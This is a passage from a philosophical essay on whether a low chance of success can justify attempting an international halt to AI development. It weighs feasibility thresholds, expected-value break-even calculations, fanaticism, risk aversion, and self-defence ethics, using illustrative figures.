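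Southwood notes that errors about feasibility are especially likely to last because we do not examine options we have already discarded. If governments decide that nobody could verify a halt, they will probably not pay for research on verification, so they may never learn they were wrong. Believing that a halt cannot be verified can also help make it true, because untracked chips keep spreading in the meantime.

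Amodei's position shows how quickly these judgements can go out of date. In January he thought it untenable even to slow AI substantially. According to a Reuters report on AsiaOne, he has argued since September that development needs to slow, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk later endorsed his essay on the subject. He may not consider the slowdown he now wants substantial, but within a year two of his main competitors had supported something close to an option he had dismissed.

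None of this refutes the threshold view, since people can misapply any rule. Its defenders could require anyone who excludes an option to specify exactly which proposal they mean and who would attempt it, and to reconsider it periodically. This would take some of the attention that the threshold was supposed to save, but that seems justified for a handful of proposals with very high stakes.

In *Political Feasibility is Political*, Spiekermann objects that appeals to "ought implies can" suggest a conceptual limit where there isn't one. This seems right about thresholds, because the meaning of "can" doesn't determine whether an 8% chance is too small. Someone who sets the threshold at 10% has made a choice that others may reasonably dispute.

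### What a fixed threshold hides

Gilabert opposes fixed thresholds in general because they hide comparisons we need. If the threshold is 50%, options with chances of 55% and 95% both count as feasible. A defender can answer that we should first exclude the hopeless options and then rank the rest by their chances. But that ranking still leaves out the options below the threshold. Suppose a halt with inspections has an 8% chance of lasting and a halt without them has a 1% chance. A threshold of 10% excludes both, so it gives negotiators no reason to prefer the one that is eight times as likely to last. It also treats a 9% chance very differently from an 11% chance, though nobody can estimate a treaty's prospects that precisely.

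A fixed threshold also leaves out what people stand to lose. Gilabert imagines strikers who could demand a 20% raise, which they would probably not get, or a 10% raise, which they very probably would. Strikers in severe poverty have good reason to settle for the 10%, but gambling on the 20% at the same odds is less of a problem for strikers who are fairly comfortable.

In Gilabert's example, a parent must draw the jack of hearts from a deck to save a child. The chance is about 2%, which is below any reasonable threshold, but the parent obviously has to draw. The best reply is to separate the attempt from its result. The parent has a duty to draw a card, which is easy enough to pass any threshold, but perhaps has no duty to draw the jack, which is too unlikely to pass.

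This reply saves the threshold, but it means that *trying* for a halt has to stay on the list of options even if a halt itself falls below the threshold. Governments can certainly open negotiations on a halt, just as the parent can certainly draw a card. Unlike drawing a card, negotiating takes effort and might have bad side effects. Those are considerations to weigh when deciding whether to negotiate, not grounds for refusing to consider it.

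### Letting the threshold depend on the stakes

Another response is to lower the threshold when more is at stake. Chahboun illustrates the difficulty with this in *The reasonability threshold in feasibility as 'conditional probability'*. Suppose someone on the fifth floor has a one in ten chance of surviving a jump. Jumping is reasonable if the building is on fire and there is no other way out, but not if she just wants to save time on the stairs and catch the last bus home. Her chance of surviving is the same in both cases. So it seems we must say either that people should sometimes do what is infeasible, or that what is feasible for them depends on their alternatives.

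Desperate strikers should play safe because they have a fairly safe option. The woman in the burning building has no such option, so she should take a chance that would normally be mad. People who disagree about a halt often disagree about which of these cases is more like ours. Someone who thinks careful development will probably go well sees a halt as the 20% raise, an ambitious demand that could lose us a good result. Someone who thinks development will probably end in catastrophe sees a halt as the woman's jump, a long shot worth taking because there is no fairly safe option.

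Chahboun notes that the dilemma has led some philosophers to give up the threshold, but she defends it. She argues that political philosophy needs a threshold rather than a scale, that a reasonable probability of success is the most plausible one, and that accepting it does not turn feasibility into a moral notion. Guillery takes the opposite side and rejects the binary definitions philosophers have offered, including Räikkä's.

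Southwood also allows the threshold to vary with the stakes, but this is hard to reconcile with his explanation of why there is a threshold. Hitting a bullseye blindfolded is unfit for deliberation because our decision to do it would not determine whether we succeed. Our decision would have no more influence over where the darts landed if a life depended on them. The stakes affect how much we should want to succeed, which on his account we weigh only after an option has qualified for deliberation.

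Gilabert's related complaint is that lowering the threshold as the stakes rise hides judgements about what is desirable in what looks like a judgement about what people can do. He would rather keep feasibility descriptive and combine it with values in a separate, explicit step.

A threshold that falls in exact proportion as the stakes rise is also redundant, because it leads to the same decisions as comparing expected values. Suppose that an attempt uses up 1 unit of value whether or not it succeeds. Comparing expected values then amounts to requiring a 10% chance of success when success is worth 10 units, and a 1% chance when it is worth 100. A distinct threshold view has to lead to different decisions in some cases. For instance, a government could require a 50% chance of success for ordinary policies and 5% for matters of national survival. It would then ignore a 4% chance of preventing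 a catastrophe, however little the attempt required. That is hard to defend in a single case, but it has some merit as a general policy because it stops people from getting any fantasy onto the agenda by claiming that the stakes are enormous.

The threshold view is more convincing as a rule about what to *rely* on. The woman in the burning building should jump, but she should not make plans that depend on her surviving. A government with an 8% chance of achieving a halt may have good reason to seek one, but it should not cut its safety research on the assumption of success. Such a rule can even use a fixed threshold without much harm, since people can still try options that fall below it.

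Amodei now seems to treat a global pause in roughly this way. Reuters reports that in December 2026 he called the chances of China joining one "very low" but said "we should try", since a pause might give researchers at least an extra year or two to work on safety. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that he supports a freeze only if other countries can verify it, and *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he doubts an agreement would last. He considers a global slowdown without a treaty more realistic, with export and security controls constraining China while the Chinese Communist Party limits AI out of fear for its own power.

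## Multiplying the odds by the stakes

A government that cannot rely on a halt may still have reason to try for one. The strength of that reason depends on the chance of success and the consequences of both success and failure. On this view, a low chance of success makes a safer alternative count for less, but only a chance of zero removes it from the comparison.

Gilabert's strikers, for example, choose between demanding a 10% raise, which they would probably get, and a 20% raise, which they probably wouldn't. Suppose the smaller demand has a 90% chance of success, the larger one has a 10% chance, and a failed demand gets them nothing. The smaller demand then yields an average raise of 9%, and the larger one 2%. At these odds, demanding 20% would be a poor bet even for the comfortable strikers, although failure would hurt them less.

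How well off the strikers are matters more when the odds of the two demands are closer. If the larger demand had an even chance, it would be worth 10 points on average, slightly more than the smaller one's 9. Strikers who value every extra pound equally should then choose the larger demand. But suppose that poor strikers need the first ten points to pay the rent, so those points are worth 10 units to them and the next ten only 4. The larger demand is then worth 0.5 × 14 = 7 units to them and the smaller one 0.9 × 10 = 9, so they should choose the smaller one.

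### Ranking the options before counting the odds

Gilabert separates two questions that people often answer together. An *evaluative* judgement is about which outcome would be best if we could be certain of getting any of them, and a *prescriptive* judgement is about what we should do given our actual chances. His example has three economies: one with little regulation, one that also helps children from poor families to develop their talents, and one that also tops up the wages of less talented workers. Someone who thinks the third is the fairest can still think so after learning that it is out of reach. Her ranking gives her a reason to prefer the second to the first, and to look for steps that might make the third achievable.

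A proposal can therefore be useful even if its authors do not expect anyone to adopt it. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a plan by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Lifland belongs, as a wish list and not another prediction. A wish list is not wrong because it will never happen, but its chance of happening is highly relevant to how much money and effort to put into it.

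Silva also proposes assessing options in two stages. If I want to know whether I can bake a chocolate cake next Sunday, I should first consider the cake on its own, not along with every other dish I like. I need to ask which dishes I can make together, and whether the cake is worth the trouble, only when I decide what to do on Sunday. Likewise, we can first estimate the chance of a halt and then consider its risks, costs and the other uses for the same effort.

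The second stage can be laborious, so Lawford-Smith suggests a shortcut of trading off how desirable an outcome is against how feasible it is. Cowen's formula for the best feasible option uses the same two inputs. Lawford-Smith admits that the shortcut will sometimes give the wrong answer because it omits the risks of the action itself, but she accepts some errors for the sake of convenience. Those risks may, however, determine whether a halt is worth attempting.

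### The break-even probability

A calculation that includes them needs five quantities:

- R is the chance of catastrophe if development presses on.
- S is the chance of catastrophe if the safer alternative is achieved.
- p is the chance that an effort to achieve it succeeds.
- d is the extra risk of catastrophe if the effort fails, perhaps because it leaves rivals more suspicious or puts a less careful developer in front.
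- c is the cost of the effort, whether or not it succeeds.

All five have to be in the same units. For instance, we would consider a cost of 0.005 as bad as an extra half a percentage point of risk.

Pressing on carries a risk of R. If governments make the effort, they face a risk of S with probability p, and of R + d with probability 1 − p, and they pay c either way. Their total is

pS + (1 − p)(R + d) + c

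The effort is better when this is less than R, which is the case when

p(R − S) > (1 − p)d + c

On the left is the risk that success would remove, multiplied by the chance of success. On the right is the harm that failure would do, multiplied by the chance of failure, plus the cost. Solving for p gives the **break-even probability**, the chance of success above which the effort has the better expected result:

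p = (c + d) / (R − S + d)

Suppose R is 0.20, S is 0.05, d is 0.01 and c is 0.005. The break-even probability is then 0.015 / 0.16, or about 9.4%. These figures are only illustrations. The following table shows how the result changes when one of them varies and the others stay the same.

| Change | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| None | 9.4% |
| Failure does no harm (d = 0) | 3.3% |
| Failure does more harm (d = 0.05) | 27.5% |
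| The safer alternative is less safe (S = 0.15) | 25% |
| Pressing on is less dangerous (R = 0.10) | 25% |
| Pressing on is more dangerous (R = 0.40) | 4.2% |
| The effort costs nothing (c = 0) | 6.3% |
| The effort costs twice as much (c = 0.01) | 12.5% |

The required chance of success depends heavily on how much harm a failed attempt would do. Two people who agree on everything else could set it at 3% or at 27%, depending on whether they think failure would be harmless or would add five percentage points of risk. The gap between R and S affects it just as much. S might be as high as 0.15 if advanced AI would have reduced other dangers, such as pandemics, that a halt would leave in place. Someone could therefore accept that AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and still think an attempt at a halt needs a one in four chance of success.

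On the original figures, an 8% chance of a lasting halt falls just short of justifying the attempt. The attempt would remove 0.08 × 0.15 = 0.012 of risk on average, but the possibility of failure would add 0.92 × 0.01 = 0.0092, and the attempt itself has a downside of 0.005, for a total of 0.0142. If failure did no harm, 8% would be more than twice the chance needed. A defender of risky AI who dismisses a halt because it has "only" an 8% chance and an advocate who thinks any chance is worth taking therefore both leave out most of the argument.

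### What the cost and the chance should include

Some costs, such as the delay to cures, arise only if the effort succeeds, so we should add them to S. If we judged the delay to be as bad as two percentage points of risk, S would in effect be 0.07 and the break-even probability would rise to 10.7%.

The cost of the effort also includes whatever else the money and goodwill could have achieved. Lawford-Smith says that if someone is unlikely to do what we want, that is no reason not to try to persuade them, at least if it is very important and we are not choosing between actions of similar value. But governments usually are choosing between such actions. If spending the same resources on safety research would have lowered the risk by one percentage point, then c is 0.015 and the break-even probability is 15.6%.

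Some projects, however, support each other. Silva points out that an outcome may be more feasible when people pursue it together with something else. A halt is worth more if researchers use the time well, and methods for checking what AI chips are doing could also help with a slowdown. Hamlin makes a related point about diseases that nobody can yet eradicate. The goal of eradicating them can still help set research priorities, even though the research uses resources that people want for other things. On the original figures, each percentage point that research adds to the chance of a halt is worth 0.0016, or about a third of the value given up by making the whole attempt.

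Estimating p is harder. Gilabert divides the strikers' task into forming the intention to strike, keeping the strike going, and winning concessions from the managers. Some workers may find it hard to bargain, or be tempted to let the others strike for them. A halt needs similar steps, and a plan that needs many things to go right is unlikely to succeed. If five independent conditions each have a 60% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all five is about 8%. Dropping one condition raises it to about 13%.

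This is one reason to prefer plans with few conditions. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* describes Barnett and Scher's comparison of four scenarios for advanced AI. According to this account, their preferred strategy, "Off Switch and Halt", depends on the fewest conditions and can succeed in several ways. Two independent routes with an 8% chance each would give about a 15% chance that at least one works. But political conditions are rarely independent. An accident that frightened one government would probably frighten its rival too, so multiplying separate chances can make a treaty look less likely than it is. For the same reason, two routes to a halt may well fail together.

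Carey's point that agents sometimes need to predict their own motives also raises the question of whether p should reflect an agent's own likely failings. In another of Gilabert's examples, Celeste, a party leader who has held office for a very long time, is considering whether to hand over to the less gifted Delia. At her best, Celeste would do more for social justice. But she has good reason to fear that she would become corrupt, and that Delia would therefore achieve more. Gilabert is torn. Celeste could resist corruption, so letting her cite her own likely failure seems too lenient. But if she stays and fails, other people will suffer.

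A government might similarly have an 8% chance of securing a halt if it persisted, but a 50% chance of giving up after the next election. If giving up means failure, it starts with only a 4% chance of success. Lawford-Smith's formula would still give 8%, because it assumes the agent's best action. The government should use 4% in the break-even calculation, since rivals and citizens will bear the consequences of a failed attempt whatever its cause. The lower figure isn't fixed, however. Gilabert says that even if Celeste ought to step down, she can work on her resolve and change the party's rules to discourage corruption. Penalties for withdrawal could likewise strengthen a government's resolve and bring its chance of success back towards 8%.

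### Efforts that achieve something less

Real efforts often end somewhere between success and complete failure, which the calculation so far leaves out. In an earlier example, governments had an 8% chance of reaching a lasting halt and a 12% chance of reaching one that ended early, which was worth 30% as much. Counting the early endings adds 0.12 × 0.045 = 0.0054 to the 0.012 of risk that the attempt removes, for a total of 0.0174. Only the 80% of attempts that never reach a halt now do harm, which comes to 0.008. Adding the other 0.005 counted against the attempt brings that to 0.013. The attempt was previously just short of worth making, and is now worth making.

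Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, takes a more general approach in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, a 2025 post. Misalignment risk is the risk that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. Greenblatt matches a plan to each of several levels of political will. The highest level is a strong international agreement that allows years of slower development. At the next level, the US government makes gaining time a priority. Below that, only the leading company is willing to use its lead for safety. Further down, most of the company is unwilling, and a small group of concerned employees has to do what it can.

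Thinking in levels changes the calculation, because an effort aimed at the top level may move the world from the bottom level to the middle one. The next table uses invented figures, not Greenblatt's.

| What happens | Risk of catastrophe | Chance without the effort | Chance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| International agreement | 5% | 4% | 6% |
| One government slows its own companies | 10% | 16% | 22% |
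| The leading company uses its lead for safety | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Nobody slows down | 25% | 40% | 32% |

The effort lowers the overall risk from 19.8% to 18.5%, or by 1.3 percentage points. Of that reduction, 0.4 points come from the better chance of an international agreement, and 0.9 come from cases in which the campaign for an agreement leads one government to act alone. If the effort also raised the risk by half a percentage point in other ways, the better chance of an agreement would not justify it, but the two benefits together easily would.

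The same effort might instead move the world down a level, for example by provoking a government into protecting its AI industry from any regulation. The table can account for this with a higher chance that nobody slows down. Either way, the chance of a treaty is only one of the figures that matter, and it may not be the most important.

### When a better chance is no advantage

Gilabert and Lawford-Smith suggest that there is a reason to choose the more feasible of two actions, although other considerations may outweigh it. Southwood replies with the case of a dictatorship that could carry out either of two equally horrendous genocides, one slightly more feasible than the other. The difference in feasibility surely gives the regime no reason at all to commit the more feasible one.

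Southwood seems right, because the formula multiplies the chance of success by the value of success. A higher chance therefore counts in favour of an action only if success would be good, and makes the action worse if success would be terrible. The reason that Gilabert and Lawford-Smith describe comes from the aim, and exists only when the aim is worth having.

Some people think a halt would be bad. Suppose someone believes it would give governments such dangerous powers, or leave so many other disasters unprevented, that S is 0.22 while R is 0.20. Then no value of p would justify the effort, and evidence that a halt is achievable ought to worry her. Arguing with her about whether a treaty is achievable would be pointless, because she disagrees about what the treaty would do.

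The point also applies to people who favour continuing AI development because it is realistic. Continued development is highly feasible, in that it will probably happen unless somebody prevents it. But this does not count in its favour if the result is likely to be worse than the alternatives. Its feasibility matters only because it makes both the benefits and the dangers of AI more likely.

### Tiny chances of enormous gains

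If we multiply chances by stakes, a large enough prize can make up for any chance above zero. Philosophers call this **fanaticism**, the view that for any good result we could have for certain, there is some vastly better result we ought to prefer even at a tiny chance. This is uncomfortable because anyone who wanted our money could promise a return so large that it might outweigh our doubts, however little we believed them.

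Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* how reasonable steps can lead there. Imagine you are about to die and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. That sounds like a good trade, and so does the next one, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades you hold a ticket for an unimaginably long life, but the chance that it works is less than one in a billion trillion, so you will almost certainly die tonight.

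You can avoid accepting the last ticket in only two ways. You could refuse one of the trades, but then you would be turning down an enormous gain because of a slight fall in the odds, no matter how large the gain was. Or you could accept that each ticket is better than the one before but deny that the last is better than the first, which gives up what seems to be a basic rule about what "better" means. Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* that we should accept conclusions of this kind, because rejecting them commits us to something worse. Bradley Monton disagrees in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, arguing that we should ignore chances that are small enough.

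The case for attempting a halt combines a low chance of success with enormous stakes, but it doesn't depend on siding with Wilkinson, because a 5% chance is not tiny in the relevant sense. People undergo surgery, found companies and fight court cases at odds like that, and a rule that ignored 5% chances would also ignore a 5% chance of human extinction. Anyone who thinks the risk from AI is large enough to worry about can hardly dismiss a halt because its chance of success is only about as large.

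The size of the stakes also matters less than it seems to. R, S and d are all chances of the same catastrophe, so its severity doesn't affect how they compare. It affects only c, because the cost of the effort is smaller relative to a worse catastrophe. If the catastrophe were a thousand times as bad as we had thought, c would fall almost to zero, but the break-even probability would fall only from 9.4% to about 6.3%. It cannot go lower while failure adds a percentage point to the risk. Vast stakes can justify an attempt with a tiny chance of success only if failure does no harm, as when Gilabert's parent draws a card from the deck.

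Fanaticism is a more serious worry for individuals. In another earlier example, the chance that two governments both attempt a halt was 0.10, campaigners could raise it to 0.12, and half of such attempts would succeed. The campaign would therefore add 0.01 to the chance of a halt and 0.01 to the chance of a failed attempt. With the present figures, it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.0015 − 0.0001 = 0.0014. If 10,000 people contribute equally, each adds about one in a million to the chance of a halt.

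Small as that chance is, the campaign saves at least 140,000 lives on average, or 14 for each campaigner, if a catastrophe means at least 100 million deaths, as it does in *Against racing to AGI*. If everyone ignored chances of one in a million, nobody would campaign and that benefit would be lost. Voters are in much the same position, since one vote seldom decides an election. Anyone proposing a rule for ignoring small chances therefore has to specify whether it applies to each person's contribution or to the group's combined effort. The second seems more sensible here, because each campaigner is helping with something that has an appreciable chance of working. Applying the rule to the combined effort would not help someone who proposed to avert the catastrophe alone by a method with a one in a billion trillion chance of working. Only the size of the stakes would support that attempt, and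 we would have to choose between Monton and Wilkinson.

### What risk aversion changes

Many people would rather have £40 for certain than a 50% chance of £100. People disagree about which side of the argument about AI this kind of caution favours. Advocates of a halt say that cautious people would not build something that might kill everyone, while their opponents say it would be reckless to stake national security on a plan that is unlikely to work.

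Expected value already accounts for one kind of caution. The poor strikers prefer the safer demand because the second ten points are worth less to them than the first. A second kind of caution gives worse results more weight than their probabilities. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory on which this can be rational. In one version, someone with an 80% chance of a good result gives it a weight of only 0.8² = 64%.

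Caution makes little difference to the decision about a halt. Pressing on and trying for a halt can both end in catastrophe. If catastrophe is the only outcome that matters, a very cautious person should choose the option with the lower total chance of it, as everyone else should. Caution matters only because a cautious person gives more weight to avoiding the worst outcome, and so less to what is given up in trying for a halt. With Buchak's squared weights, the break-even probability falls from 9.4% to 8.2%. Choosing the option with the least bad worst case would not help either, because the worst case is a catastrophe for both options.

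Someone may instead be averse to *wasting effort*. An attempt with an 8% chance of success will probably fail, and it is unpleasant to spend a career on something that comes to nothing. This could be a good reason for a particular person to do other work, but it is a poor reason for a government not to try, because its citizens care much more about surviving than about whether its diplomats feel their time was well spent.

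### What unreliable estimates change

Nobody knows the chance of a halt to within a percentage point. This uncertainty is not by itself a reason to do nothing, because the decision to continue developing risky AI relies on estimates too. Someone who says we cannot know whether a halt would succeed probably cannot know the risk of catastrophe either, and has no good basis for assuming it is low.

If governments must choose now, once and for all, they can use an average. Suppose they think it equally likely that the true chance of success is 2% or 14%. For the purposes of the decision this is the same as 8%, which on the original figures means that they should not try. However, they may be able to find out more before committing themselves. Suppose that a year of preliminary talks would show which figure is right, at a cost of 0.001, and that breaking off the talks would do no harm. They should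 then hold the talks and go ahead only if the chance turns out to be 14%. That plan has an expected value of

0.5 × (0.14 × 0.15 − 0.86 × 0.01 − 0.005) − 0.001 = 0.0027

whereas committing themselves at once has an expected value of minus 0.0022. An attempt that is a bad bet as a single decision may be a good one in stages. Much depends on whether governments can withdraw quietly. If breaking off the talks did as much damage as a failed treaty, the advantage would disappear.

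Errors in the estimates may also lean in one direction. Someone who picks the best-looking of a dozen unlikely plans will tend to have overestimated its chances, so she should expect it to do somewhat worse than she estimated. People who have spent years working for a treaty may overrate its prospects, while companies that would lose money under one have a motive to underrate them. These biases are a reason to ask people without a stake in the answer, and to publish separate estimates of p, d, R and S instead of a single verdict on feasibility. Two governments might both conclude that a halt is not worth attempting, one because it expects its rival to refuse and the other because it fears what would follow a refusal. Better inspections could change the first government's mind, but the second would need some assurance that a failed negotiation would not leave it worse off.

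## Whether low odds can justify imposing the risk on others

The break-even calculation adds up risks and benefits regardless of who bears them. Suppose a driver is late for a job interview and has only a 10% chance of arriving on time if he keeps to the speed limit. Those odds do not entitle him to speed past a school, even if he would probably not hit anyone, because the children would bear a risk they never agreed to for his benefit. An ambulance driver might be justified in going faster, but only because her patient could die.

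A third view of risky AI starts from the claim that people who endanger others owe them a justification, and that the low odds of achieving a safer alternative are not enough on their own. Those odds may still be part of a justification, and the ethics of self-defence gives some idea of how large a part.

### Necessity in self-defence

Most philosophers agree that defensive force must be necessary. If you can stop an attacker by breaking her leg, you may not kill her. On the simplest account, a harm is necessary if the defender could not avert the threat by doing less harm. Seth Lazar argues in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012) that this account is inadequate, mainly because it assumes every option is equally likely to work.

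In Lazar's example, a defender can shoot his attacker dead, with a 90% chance of saving his own life, or disarm her and break her rib, with a 50% chance. If an option counts as an alternative whenever it has some chance of success, he has to disarm her, even if the chance were only 10%, which gives no weight to his life. If an option counts only when its chance is equal or better, he may shoot her even if disarming her would work 85% of the time, killing her for an extra five percentage points of safety. We could count options with a "similar" chance, but the same problem would arise at whatever cutoff we chose.

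Lazar therefore compares the options two at a time, asking whether the extra protection one offers justifies the extra harm it risks. Suppose one option inflicts 10 units of harm and averts 10, while another inflicts 15 and averts 14. The second inflicts five more units to avert four more, so it is unnecessary even though it is more effective. The comparison includes harm to bystanders, which counts for more than harm to the attacker. It is also based on the evidence a reasonable person would have. A defender who shoots still passes the test if pressing a hidden button would have raised a barrier, but he could not have known about the button.

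On this account, a safer option's low odds of success can help justify a more harmful one. If disarming the attacker had a 0.1 chance of success and shooting her had a 0.9 chance, most people would let the defender shoot. But the people risky AI endangers are not attackers. Lazar thinks harming people who have done nothing to lose their protection is hardly ever justifiable, except as a lesser evil when the harm is very slight and prevents something very serious.

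The defender may also have only one chance, whereas governments that fail to agree on a halt can usually go back to developing AI. Suppose he could try to disarm his attacker first, with a 0.1 chance of success, and would still have a 0.85 chance with the gun if that failed. His chance of survival would be

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.865

instead of 0.9. He would give up 3.5 percentage points of safety, and the chance that he kills his attacker would fall from 90% to 76.5%. He should try to disarm her first if her life counts for more than about a quarter as much as his. If the bullet would also kill a bystander, the case for trying first is overwhelming.

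Lazar adds that necessity is harder to satisfy when we are unsure whether the threat is real or unjustified. In extreme cases, people might have to use non-violent means that are highly unlikely to succeed. Someone who builds risky AI to forestall a more dangerous rival therefore needs good evidence that the rival poses a real and unjustified threat. Lazar accepts a more permissive standard for war, since otherwise hardly any killing in war would be justified. Governments might claim the same standard for an AI race, but they would have to show that the race is enough like a just war.

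### The least restrictive means

When a government limits people's rights, courts in many countries apply a related test that requires it to use the least restrictive means of achieving its aim. In the test's strict form, an alternative counts only if it would achieve the aim equally well. If a city bans a march to prevent a riot, for example, the ban passes the test if using extra police instead would be slightly less reliable.

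Lazar finds a similar structure in the law of armed conflict. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires armed forces to choose the one that endangers civilians least. His objection about the 0.85 chance applies here too, because under this rule a small advantage in effectiveness can outweigh any amount of extra harm.

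A separate proportionality requirement, which rules out harm that is excessive for the aim, does not fully solve this. Lazar understands proportionality as a comparison with doing no harm at all, so an action can be proportionate even though a slightly less effective alternative would have been far less harmful.

### A halt with a one in ten chance

The two tests can disagree about a halt. In the earlier example, the risk of catastrophe was 20% if development pressed on and 5% under a halt, and a failed attempt added one percentage point. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success, and governments press on when it fails, the overall risk is

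0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 21% = 19.4%

Pressing on without attempting a halt therefore imposes an extra 0.6 points of risk. The attempt would take effort, which we valued at 0.5 points, and a successful halt would delay cures, which we valued at 2 points. With a one in ten chance of success, the expected loss from delay is 0.2 points, which brings the total downside of the attempt to 0.7 points.

Under the strict legal test, pressing on is permissible if the aim is to obtain the benefits of AI as soon as possible. A halt would delay those benefits even if it were certain to succeed, so it is not an equally effective alternative, and its low odds are irrelevant. But if the aim is to obtain the benefits *without a catastrophe*, attempting a halt is slightly more effective than pressing on, so pressing on fails the test. Because the result depends on how the government describes its aim, there is good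 reason to give others a say in that description.

The result of Lazar's test depends on how we weigh the risk. If we give every point equal weight, the extra risk of 0.6 is less than 0.7, and governments may proceed. If imposing a risk on people who did not agree to it is twice as serious as making an effort or delaying a benefit of the same size, the extra risk counts as 1.2, which is more than 0.7, and governments must attempt a halt first. This weighting lowers the break-even probability from 10.7% to 8.3%.

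Someone who thinks withholding a cure is as bad as causing a death will reject this weighting, and patients who die waiting for a cure did not agree to the delay either. But many people share Lazar's view that inflicting harm needs more justification than allowing it.

On these figures, no weighting of this kind would support an attempt with a 5% chance of success. The overall risk would rise to 20.2%, because the likely failure would add more risk than the unlikely success would remove, and both changes would affect the same people. The third view therefore doesn't require governments to try for a halt however low the odds are.

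### Unwilling or unable

If a halt has only a 10% chance because governments and companies don't want one, it is unclear whether they can cite those odds in their own defence. Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, argues that being unwilling to do something does not remove the duty to do it. He accepts for the sake of argument that "ought" implies "can", but on his account people can do something if they would tend to succeed if they tried and did not give up. That may be true even of someone who cannot bring herself to try.

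Estlund's main example is Bill, who dumps his household rubbish by the road. Bill is so selfish that he cannot summon the will to dispose of it properly, though he has no phobia or compulsion. Estlund thinks it would be silly for Bill to claim that this exempts him from having to do so. In his view, the same plea would fail for each person who made it, even if the whole human race were like Bill.

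Many defences of risky AI resemble that queue. A company says it cannot stop because its investors would object, and its rivals say the same. On Estlund's view, this shared pressure does not give any of them a better justification, although it may make a voluntary pause less likely.

Gilabert replies that Bill is a poor example. We have no reason to believe that Bill *cannot* will himself to dispose of his rubbish properly, only that he *will not*, or that he finds it hard. The convincing cases of people who cannot will something involve phobias and similar conditions, which Estlund sets aside, allowing that they may cancel a duty. Gilabert's deeper objection is that disposing of rubbish properly is an intentional action, and nobody can do something intentionally without being able to will it. If "ought" implies "can", then for intentional actions it also implies "can will".

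Gilabert seems right that the example is weak, but his reply does not help a company that would rather not stop. He and Estlund agree that a company that is merely unwilling to stop still has a duty to do so. To escape that duty, it would have to show something like Phelps's phobia of jellyfish, and pressure from investors is more like a senator's fear of losing her seat.

Estlund also distinguishes a justification from an excuse. Suppose someone could save lives by crossing a glass bridge high above the Grand Canyon but is too afraid of heights. Her fear may make her less blameworthy, but she still ought to cross. Her fear would be a much worse excuse if she could bring herself to cross for a cat, or only for people of her own race. By the same reasoning, a government that says it cannot bring itself to admit foreign inspectors has a weak excuse if it already admits them under nuclear treaties.

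### People who helped close off the safer course

Sometimes people truly cannot take the safer course, but only because of what they did earlier. In a passage that Carey quotes, Southwood says we criticise people for not doing something infeasible when they made it infeasible, deliberately or through negligence, when they neglected to make it feasible, or when the obstacle is a flaw in their own character.

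Each has a counterpart in AI. A company might race until its rivals no longer trust any promise to stop, or lobby against the laws a halt would need. A government might never pay for research on inspections. Or the two sides might be too greedy or suspicious to negotiate. Carey's point that blame depends on what was feasible earlier applies to all of these, including character flaws that people could have changed earlier.

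Being to blame for a dilemma does not settle what someone may do in it. Suppose a man throws away his pepper spray to have an excuse to use his gun, and then somebody tries to kill him. Lazar's test compares only the options that are actually available, so shooting may now be necessary. We need not conclude that the man must let himself die, but he bears a responsibility for the attacker's death that an ordinary defender would not. If his shot would endanger a bystander, he should arguably accept more danger to himself to protect the bystander, because he created the dilemma.

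A company that helped make a halt infeasible is in a similar position. If a halt is infeasible, refusing to admit it would not protect anyone. But the company has a greater duty than others to repair the damage, for instance by funding verification research or supporting laws it once opposed.

The company has a much weaker case if it is still obstructing a halt. Suppose the chance of a halt is 10% while the company lobbies against regulation, and would be 15% if it and its allies stopped. They cannot cite the 10%, because their own present conduct is part of the obstacle. On the figures above, an attempt with a 15% chance lowers the risk from 20% to 18.6%, a reduction of 1.4 points instead of 0.6. That reduction justifies the attempt even without extra weight for the people at risk.

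There is also a practical reason to be strict about this. If companies that wanted to build risky AI could justify it by making a halt infeasible, they would have an incentive to wreck the alternatives.

But opposing a particular regulation is not always obstruction. A company might think a bill is badly drafted, or that it would burden careful developers and leave careless ones alone. A single company may also have had little effect on the prospects of a halt, even if the industry as a whole has had a large one. It matters what the company supported instead, and whether it stopped obstructing once it understood the danger.

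### Professor Procrastinate

In their 1986 article *Oughts, Options, and Actualism*, Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter used the case of Professor Procrastinate to ask how people should take their own failings into account. A journal invites him to review a book. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review, and he is able to do so. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and the book will get no review, which would be the worst result. If he declines, someone else will write an adequate review. The question is whether he ought to accept.

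The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes the two standard answers. **Possibilism** is the view that people ought to do whatever is part of the best course of action open to them over their lives. On this view, Procrastinate ought to accept, because the best thing he could do is accept and write the review. **Actualism** is the view that people ought to choose the act that would turn out best, given what they would in fact do afterwards. For an actualist, he ought to decline, because if he accepts he will not write the review.

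The main objection to possibilism is that people who act on it may bring about the worst possible outcome, however terrible that is. If someone's life depends on the review, it seems perverse to tell Procrastinate to accept when we know he will not write it. Possibilists answer that he has an unconditional duty to accept and write the review, and a conditional duty to decline if he is not going to write it.

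They make a similar point about advice. A friend of Procrastinate's should probably tell him to decline, but good advice does not always match what the person ought to do. The philosopher Fred Feldman imagines a child who always does the opposite of what we say. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, we should tell him to turn left, although he ought to turn right.

Actualism seems too lenient, since someone can lose a duty by being unreliable enough. It also seems to imply that Procrastinate has two duties he cannot fulfill together. He ought to decline, but he also ought to accept and write the review, since that would be better. In a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), Jackson and Pargetter accept both claims. He ought to decline only because he would not write the review. If he did accept and write it, that reason would disappear, and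 he would have done everything he ought to do.

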